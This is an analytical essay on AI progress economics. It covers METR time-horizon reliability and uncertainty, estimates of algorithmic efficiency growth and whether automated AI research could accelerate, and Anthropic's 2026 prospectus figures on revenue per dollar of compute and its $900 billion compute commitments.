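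Sinha and colleagues also tested how real models behave over many steps. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total, so it needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own. Five of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, got fewer than half of its runs right after 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall below half.

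Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of previous turns, later accuracy fell further. Larger models lasted for more turns, and the gains didn't seem to diminish, though no model family included more than four sizes. Training models to reason stopped their own errors from misleading them, but making them larger did not.

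In another test, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. Under the formula, this nearly fivefold difference corresponds to per-step accuracies of about 99.97 and 99.84 percent, and few exams have enough questions to detect a gap that small. Real tasks also differ from the formula because an agent can sometimes notice and fix a mistake.

The formula also shows how much a horizon depends on the required success rate. A model with 99 percent accuracy per step can complete 22 steps with 80 percent success, but only one step with 99 percent success. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's best-known chart requires only 50 percent success and therefore does not address reliability. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50 percent and, according to Naam, 4 hours at 80 percent.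 The formula predicts about 5 hours at 80 percent.

Marcus's objection matters a lot to a company deciding what work to give a model. It matters less for the return on compute, because the exponent depends on how fast the horizon grows, and Marcus himself says the 80 percent chart has the same general shape. Nobody has comparable data for 95 or 99 percent success, where growth could be slower.

### The margin of error

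METR can estimate a model's time horizon well only if its tasks include some that the model usually fails, and it has been running out of those. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as "nearly saturated". As the hard tasks run out, choices in the analysis affect the estimates more. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less.

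*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate. The upper limit is more than 12 times the lower one, a difference of over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

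Uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon makes the exponent uncertain too. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6 followed 35 months later. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, the doubling time over that period was about 4.7 months and the exponent for compute was 1.1. The lower limit of 5.3 hours gives an exponent of 0.94, which is slightly less than proportional, and the upper limit of 66 hours gives 1.5, which is well above proportional. A line through all of METR's models is more reliable than a trend based on two.

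METR's November update includes much longer tasks, but human completion times for the new set are mostly estimates, according to Faisal. Becker had warned that if horizons kept doubling, it would become hard to build and check long enough tasks between evaluations.

### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Lee points out that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, and that their goals may change along the way. People may also disagree about whether finished work was done well.

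OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models succeed at tasks their employees assign. From these figures, Naam estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the models used. The task lengths inferred from ECI scores and METR's tests are about six hours, or 41 times the Google figure, and about nine hours, or 33 times the OpenAI figure.

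Part of the gap arises because METR rates a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who already knows the code may need as little as a tenth of that time. Even dividing by the full factor of ten would leave the benchmark-based horizons three to four times too long. Naam also compares real work with horizons extrapolated from an index, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. But OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

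Naam reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, the exponent for real work is lower than the one for benchmarks, perhaps by a lot. This slower growth matters more than the size of the gap, because a horizon that was always 33 times shorter would double just as often and imply the same return on compute.

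However, four months is a short period, and Faisal's summary that the gap has roughly tripled since June is hard to interpret. On METR's trend, benchmark horizons would grow by a factor of only about 2.2 in that time. Even with no progress on real work, the gap would triple only if the forecasts in the comparison had risen faster than METR's trend.

In METR's latest tests, models also improved more slowly on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The slower progress is likely because RL works best on checkable tasks. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below the bar.

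Models have improved faster on freelance projects, which are closer to paid work than METR's software tasks. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs found that the best success rate rose more than sixfold, from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*). But the success rate is still in the low part of the sigmoid, where proportional growth is fastest, and about five in six projects fail.

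## Whether easy algorithmic improvements are running out

Task length is nearly proportional to effective compute if algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Most measurements show efficiency growing at roughly that rate or faster. But they differ widely, and some of the growth they record comes from larger training runs, not new ideas. Developers have also expanded their research staff quickly, so efficiency could keep rising even if each researcher contributes less and less.

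### How fast efficiency is growing

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a result, such as a loss or a benchmark score, and comparing the compute needed to reach it at two dates. If a method from 2024 needed $10^{25}$ FLOP to reach some score and a method from 2025 needs $2.5 \times 10^{24}$, efficiency rose fourfold in that year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares estimates for language-model training from two studies by Anson Ho and colleagues, one by Aaron Scher, and Whitfill and colleagues' paper on time horizons.

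| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 times |
| Epoch AI newsletter's best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |

The last row also allows for gains in RL and other post-training, which the four studies mostly miss.

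The ranges are wide because there are few models to compare, since developers rarely publish how much compute they used and benchmarks quickly become too easy. Comparing just two models can give implausible results. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or more than 200 million. Studies that fit a statistical model to hundreds of systems avoid such results, but the 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than that study's estimate.

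A gain of tenfold a year would also make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that changes to network design and training algorithms can explain so much, and thinks better data explains a large part. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this at small scale by combining model recipes from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2 with text collections from 2019 to 2025. On what they call a naive interpretation of the results, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data.

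Some efficiency gains attributed to data depend on compute used earlier to train another model. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capability with 3 percent of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. A developer that already has a large model does save compute this way, but a study that counts only the small model's training compute will show a thirtyfold gain in efficiency.

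### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied whether progress takes more and more research. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of an output divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years for nearly half a century. But by the time they wrote, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by about 6.8 percent a year. They found similar declines in research on crops and medicine, and in more than 85 percent of the companies they examined.

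A standard model of research makes the growth rate of efficiency, $S$, depend on research effort, $R$, and on the efficiency already reached:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto R^{\lambda} S^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many of them make less than twice as much progress. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Multiplying both sides by $S^{\beta}$ and adding up over time shows that $S^{\beta}$ grows with the running total of $R^{\lambda}$. If research effort grows at a steady rate, this means

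$$S \propto (\text{cumulative effort})^{r}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

Each doubling of cumulative effort therefore produces $r$ doublings of efficiency. To estimate $r$, researchers usually divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For chips, Bloom and colleagues' figures are about 35 percent a year for efficiency and 6.8 percent for effort, which makes $r$ roughly 5.

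An $r$ of 5 is high, even though chip research is a famous example of ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling of density took about 15 percent more research than the one before, which is a slow rate of depletion. Whether progress slows down depends on how fast easy improvements run out and how fast research effort grows, so the evidence that they are running out doesn't by itself imply a slowdown.

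The value of $r$ matters most if AI systems take over the research. Suppose they do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. For simplicity, let $\lambda$ be 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, then $r$ is 2, and each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the last but, because the workforce has doubled, only 0.71 times as long. If $\beta$ is 1.5, then $r$ is about 0.67, and each doubling takes 2.83 times as much research as the last, so it takes 1.41 times as long even with twice as many researchers.

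| Doubling of efficiency | Months if $r = 2$ | Months if $r = 0.67$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 48 |

Ideas get harder to find in both columns, but with an $r$ of 2, the growing workforce more than offsets this, and progress accelerates without more chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) calls this a software intelligence explosion. The formula implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so it must stop applying before then. With an $r$ of 0.67, progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

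### Gains from compute that look like gains from ideas

Estimates of $r$ attribute all growth in efficiency to research, but some of it may come from increases in compute. An improvement is scale-dependent if it saves a larger multiple of compute in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$ FLOP. A developer that adopted the design early and then enlarged its runs would see efficiency rise for years without finding another improvement.

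Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect by training small language models with older and newer methods. Most changes to individual components, such as the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the oldest design, but combining the changes in one model produced only a 7.9-fold one.

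Changing the whole design of the network had a much larger effect. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Transformers, which compare all the tokens in a passage with each other, then replaced them. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above the floor.

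The gap widens because the two designs improve at different rates. In the experiments, reducible loss fell as $C^{-0.093}$ for Transformers and as $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that an LSTM needs to match a Transformer:

$$C_{\text{LSTM}} \propto C_{\text{Transformer}}^{\,0.093/0.067} \approx C_{\text{Transformer}}^{\,1.39}$$

The Transformer's advantage, $C_{\text{LSTM}}/C_{\text{Transformer}}$, therefore grows as its compute to the power 0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, even though the architecture stays the same.

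Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, where efficiency had improved about 3,360-fold since 2012. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers accounted for a factor of 352, the 2022 rule for dividing compute between model size and text for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The first two gains depend on the amount of compute, and together they made up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

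These totals are very uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves still matching the measured results at $10^{16}$ FLOP. The experiments also leave out RL and don't test the effect of better data. They give good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence about how large that advantage is in today's training runs.

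The choice of baseline can determine whether there seems to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* disputes the constant factor of two. It cites later studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold gains from mixture of experts, and those gains increased with compute.

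Algorithmic improvements that depend on scale complicate the calculation of effective compute. If a larger run makes an existing algorithm more valuable, the calculation counts the extra gain as algorithmic progress. But a developer deciding whether to enlarge its next run should count that gain as a return on compute, because it wouldn't get the gain without the larger run. OpenAI's explanation for the fall in its losses in 2026 also leaves open whether to attribute the gain to algorithms or compute.

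Davidson agrees the effect inflates estimates of $r$ but thinks it is probably small in companies' own figures. In another invented example, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would take $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of the larger run, it would have to use the new methods to train a model with only $10^{25}$ FLOP. If matching that smaller model with the old methods takes $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times.

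Compute only tripled between the two measurements, so the error is more limited than in a decade-long comparison of the Transformer with LSTMs, which includes many such increases. Even so, correcting the gain from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers $r$ by about a quarter, because $r$ depends on the logarithm of the gain. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which would mean slowing rather than accelerating progress. Davidson is also guessing at how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would resolve this uncertainty.

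### Whether AI researchers can make up for harder ideas

Eth and Davidson argue that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), an economist at the research organization GovAI, collects estimates of $r$. The central estimates run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and most have ranges that include 1. Tadepalli also makes a new estimate by comparing four measures of efficiency with the growth of staff at AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year.

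The last column of the table divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff, with both in logarithms.

| Measure | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Inference cost of a fixed score on science questions, net of cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Pretraining compute for a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Compute for a fixed score in image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
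| Pretraining gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times | 0.10 |
| Tadepalli's weighted average | 2.5 times | 1.07 |

Tadepalli gives half the weight to inference because inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. The 95 percent interval for the average runs from 0.45 to 2.52, which is compatible with either rapid acceleration or a marked slowdown. Three of the measures go back to about 2012, but the staff figures mostly begin in late 2022. If staff grew more slowly before then, the true $r$ for those three measures would be higher.

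The fourth measure is too low for this purpose because it excludes the Transformer, and an equally good invention would still help a developer whose compute had stopped growing. Forethought takes a better approach by estimating how fast efficiency would have grown at a constant $10^{18}$ FLOP. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, it found that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Using that slower rate for pretraining would nearly halve $r$. Most of the slower growth still came from a single invention, so the estimate is weak evidence of how often developers will find another like it.

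Cheaper AI labor also helps only with tasks that AI can do. In Tadepalli's model, research needs many kinds of work, and the tasks that only people can do eventually slow the rest. Acceleration therefore also requires AI to take over those remaining tasks quickly enough. From METR's time horizons and task lengths, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. On the same scale as $r$, where anything above 1 is fast enough, the estimated speed of automation is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. If horizons on real work grow much more slowly than on METR's tests, as Naam finds, the figure would be lower.

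Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli doesn't regard this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from a time when people did most of the research. The more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the simulations. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore be the most useful evidence on whether AI labor can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

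Naam is more skeptical and argues that returns diminish at every step. Diminishing returns alone don't rule out acceleration, since returns also diminished in chip research, where $r$ was about 5. Acceleration depends on how strongly returns diminish over the whole loop, from better models to more AI labor, more research and better models again. Naam reports that experiments at OpenAI grew far more slowly than token use, which suggests that more AI labor leads to very little additional research. If research output rose as slowly as the number of experiments, an $r$ of 1.07 would fall to about 0.1. But a shortage of chips could also explain the slow growth in experiments.

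### The limit set by experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute used in experiments. If that compute is counted as a research input alongside staff, growth in total input rises from 2.4-fold to about 3.2-fold a year, and Tadepalli's $r$ falls from 1.07 to 0.80.

How much this limits AI researchers depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Tadepalli cites estimates by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu of the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is zero, researchers need both in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted all research compute, but close to zero when they counted only experiments near the scale of frontier models. If the second estimate is right, a million extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips.

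Scale-dependent improvements make the second case more plausible, because small experiments can't reliably identify them. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering in which removing poor text helped small runs, but with enough compute, keeping everything worked best. An AI researcher limited to small experiments might therefore adopt filtering and reject something as valuable as the Transformer.

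However, scale dependence could also mean, as Forethought suggests, that each increase in compute opens up new improvements that researchers couldn't have found before. In that case, an intelligence explosion would be more likely at $10^{32}$ FLOP than at $10^{27}$, even if chip supplies stopped growing in both cases. The past rate of discovery would then be a poor guide to the future rate, which could be higher or lower.

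Improving data might also require fewer large experiments. Epoch AI pointed out that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and suggested that AI researchers might make rapid progress just by building better tasks for RL. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considered ways a data shortage could stop the acceleration and concluded that a shortage would probably only slow it.

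*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that experiments are now the best way to narrow these disagreements. For example, a company could give some of its researchers much less compute and measure how much their progress slows. Epoch AI's newsletter leans towards compute being a strong limit, but still gives about a 15 percent chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year.

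## Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute

Better algorithms and longer time horizons help a developer's finances only if customers will pay for them. Until October 2026, outsiders relied mostly on leaks and estimates to judge whether customers would. On 26 October, Anthropic filed a prospectus (Form S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as a company must before it sells shares to the public. The prospectus contained the first detailed accounts from a stand-alone developer of frontier models. Anthropic amended it on 2 November, adding third-quarter results, and again on 10 November.

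In these accounts, the output is revenue and the input is compute and infrastructure expense, which covers training, research and serving models to customers. Anthropic calls the ratio of revenue to this expense "compute efficiency", though it has little to do with algorithmic efficiency. The input is measured in dollars, so the ratio depends on chip prices as well as on how much computation the chips do.

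### Serving customers and research

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Anthropic doesn't publish the split between uses, so the last two rows are the outlet's estimates, a maximum for free access and a minimum for research.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
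| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Anthropic earned $1.14 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2025, and $6.84 a year later. It runs its compute as a single pool and says that customers want more than it can supply, so it could have moved chips from research to serving customers and probably earned more right away. Instead, it used about two-thirds of its compute for research and internal work, which suggests that it expected a dollar spent on research to eventually be worth at least as much as a dollar spent on serving customers.

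The revenue figure includes the fees that cloud platforms and other partners take for reselling Claude. Partner fees and marketing together equaled about 19 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026. Subtracting them would lower revenue per dollar of compute from $1.82 to about $1.47.

### The extra dollar

Between the two half-years, revenue rose by $15.13 billion and compute expense by $6.62 billion. The marginal figure is

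$$\frac{16.29 - 1.16}{8.95 - 2.33} = \frac{15.13}{6.62} \approx 2.29$$

Anthropic therefore took in about $2.29 more for each extra dollar it spent on compute. Its average revenue per dollar of compute was $1.82 in the first half of 2026, up from $0.50 a year earlier. Over that year, compute spending rose 3.8-fold and revenue 14-fold, so revenue nearly quadrupled each time spending doubled.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute changed sharply in the middle of 2026, which half-year figures don't show, so the figures below are quarterly. The ratios for early 2025 and mid-2026 come from Tom's Hardware, and the one for late 2025 comes from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Growth rates come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Revenue and third-quarter costs come from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.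 Several of the compute figures are approximate because they come from dividing revenue by a rounded ratio.

| Quarter | Revenue ($bn) | Compute ($bn) | Revenue per dollar of compute | Extra revenue per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.40 | – |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.57 | 0.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 2.96 | 0.69 | 0.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.40 | 6.2 |
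| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 2.08 | 3.2 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 | 1.3 |

Marginal revenue per dollar of compute rises from under $1 to more than $6, then falls to just over $1, all within a year. No property of the models changes that fast, which is a good reason to doubt that the figure measures what compute itself produces.

### Why this is not a causal return

Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When it ordered much of the compute it used in early 2026, it was earning less than $1 billion a quarter and could not know how many customers it would have. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 therefore hardly depended on demand in those months. If customers had spent half as much, the bill would have been nearly the same, and marginal revenue per dollar of compute would have been a little over $1 instead of $2.29.

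Research spending also comes earlier than the revenue it produces. About $4.7 billion of the extra $6.6 billion went into training, research and internal use, and much of that can bring in revenue only through later models. Revenue in early 2026 depended heavily on research from 2025, when compute spending was much lower.

Anthropic's models, prices and products also changed at the same time. It was selling better models than a year earlier, and companies were using Claude Code, its programming agent, for much more of their work. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Subtracting Sacra's figures for Anthropic leaves roughly $21 billion and $40 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue about doubled while Anthropic's grew sevenfold, although both companies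 were adding compute quickly.

These errors don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. If customers were waiting for capacity, spending more on chips to serve them could have raised revenue by considerably more than $2.29 per dollar. A causal estimate would need an event that changed Anthropic's compute but not the demand for it, such as a late delivery of chips, and the accounts aren't detailed enough to identify one.

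### Whether each model repays its training

Anthropic had never made an operating profit before the second quarter of 2026. In a 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, Dario Amodei explained how a developer could lose money every year even if all its models were profitable. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the company spends $1 billion on the next model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, when the company spends $10 billion on a third. Every model earns twice its training cost, but the company loses $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025.

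Suppose that training spending $K$ multiplies by $g$ each year, and that a model earns $m$ times its training cost in the following year, after the cost of running it. The company's result in year $t$ is then

$$mK_{t-1} - K_t = K_t\left(\frac{m}{g} - 1\right)$$

With $m = 2$ and $g = 10$, the company loses 80 cents for every dollar it spends on training. If $g$ fell to 1.5, it would make a profit of 33 cents per dollar with the same models. It breaks even when $g$ equals $m$, so a loss may only mean that training spending is growing by a larger factor than the multiple of its cost that each model earns back.

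The accounts do not break down revenue or cost by model, but they allow a rough test of all the models together. In the first half of 2025, about $140 million, or 12 percent of revenue, remained after the cost of serving customers. After partner fees and marketing, a little over $20 million, or 2 percent, remained. Anthropic had spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 alone. At the first-half rate, the models on sale when Amodei gave his example were not close to repaying their training, whatever they may have earned later.

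In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $10.7 billion, two-thirds of its revenue, left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That is up to nine times the $1.20 billion it spent on research and internal compute in the first half of 2025. The ratio, $m$, is lower when measured against the second half of 2025, because total compute spending had risen to about $5 billion. If half to two-thirds of that went into research, $m$ was between 3 and 4 after only six months of sales. Research compute had meanwhile grown about fivefold in a year. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic could pay for the next generation out of current sales and still make an operating profit of $974 million.

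So in 2026 Anthropic's models as a group did better than Amodei's example requires. Whether each model did depends on which costs are charged to it. Denain and Wu found that final runs take only a small part of research compute spending, so a model charged only for its final run will nearly always look profitable. If it is also charged for its share of experiments and abandoned models, it may not. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors it can't guarantee the success of any training run. Revenue from the models that reach customers has to cover the failed runs too. Amodei's example also assumes that a model sells for long enough at a good price.

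### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI has not filed a public prospectus, but the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 results public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or 38 cents per dollar of total cost. Anthropic's revenue was about 33 cents per dollar of operating cost in the first nine months of 2025 and 96 cents in the same months of 2026.

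A comparison of compute alone is much rougher. Close to half of OpenAI's costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, and it earned nearly 80 cents per dollar of those payments. Anthropic earned about 62 cents per dollar of compute that year. But some of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft may have been for things other than compute, and OpenAI also rents compute from other suppliers. The two companies were probably in a similar position in 2025, when neither came close to covering its costs. There are no equivalent accounts for OpenAI in 2026, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's improvement is typical of the industry or came partly at OpenAI's expense.

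### The third quarter

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Compute expense rose 78 percent in the third quarter. Each extra dollar of compute came with only about $1.25 of extra revenue, and at that rate doubling compute spending would raise revenue by about 60 percent. Revenue had gone from growing much faster than compute spending to growing more slowly.

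Some of the decline came from the price of compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, which costs "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. Anthropic doesn't say how much more. If short-term compute cost 50 percent more, the same chips at long-term prices would have cost $1.7 billion less, and revenue per dollar would have been about $2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter. If Anthropic also used little short-term compute in the second quarter, the return per FLOP may hardly have fallen.

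Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about another $600 million. Adding it back raises the ratio only from 1.72 to 1.78, and even this overstates the increase if, as is likely, lower prices attracted some extra use.

The slower growth in sales is harder to explain. Anthropic says it is still short of compute, but it also says it cut some prices while preserving its margins. A company that can't serve all its customers has little reason to cut prices unless rivals force it to or its own costs are falling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames several unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI and perhaps the season, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the more worrying possibility that demand for Claude Code and other products is nearing saturation.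 Sacra estimates that annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, or 23 percent in three months. If that is right, growth had slowed further by the time Anthropic published its accounts.

The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, but the loss included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge and stock-based pay, profit rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, while the margin fell from 19 to 15 percent. Stock-based pay, which came to $1.1 billion, is still a cost to shareholders.

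Apart from compute and the donation charge, Anthropic's costs took about a third of its revenue, so it needed roughly $1.50 of revenue per dollar of compute to break even. It averaged $1.72, but the marginal figure was $1.25, so the compute Anthropic added in the third quarter did not pay for itself within the quarter. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) cites TechCrunch's view that the lower margin is more likely a blip, because Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity in dedicated datacenters. However, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), Anthropic expects to use still more short-term compute in the near future and warns that margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support.

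### Commitments of $900 billion

Anthropic has signed contracts for far more compute than it now uses. Tom's Hardware added up the deals named in the original filing and got about $800 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the total rose to $895.4 billion in the first amendment and $900.9 billion in the second. Substantially all of these future payments are for compute and infrastructure. Some of the largest contracts are much easier for Anthropic to leave than others.

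| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five years from each delivery | No, except on default |
| Google | At least $121 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
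| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only after a breach or for undelivered capacity |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Mostly, if Lambda doesn't secure its site in time |

Anthropic owes Google and Amazon the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total is conditional or can be cancelled, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). The remaining $680 billion or so is harder to get out of. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that the total excludes a possible $150 billion to $175 billion under deals without fixed amounts.

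The near-term payments look manageable. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, compared with about $39 billion a year at its third-quarter rate of compute spending. To keep earning $1.72 per dollar of compute, it would need revenue of about $122 billion, roughly 50% more than Sacra's estimate of $80 billion for the end of October. If revenue stayed at $80 billion and other costs still took a third of it, Anthropic would lose about $17 billion over the year. It could survive such a loss for several years, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September and expected another $84.6 billion from its share sale and a private placement.

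Anthropic expects to incur $447.5 billion of the commitments before 2031, which works out to roughly $116 billion a year after September 2027. To maintain its third-quarter ratio, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, and more if it signs new contracts. Revenue has grown 12-fold in the past year, so a threefold increase over several years is plausible, but current contracts secure very little of it. By the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, about 1.5 percent of what Anthropic had committed to its suppliers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of first-half revenue depended on customers' usage. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue over nine months.

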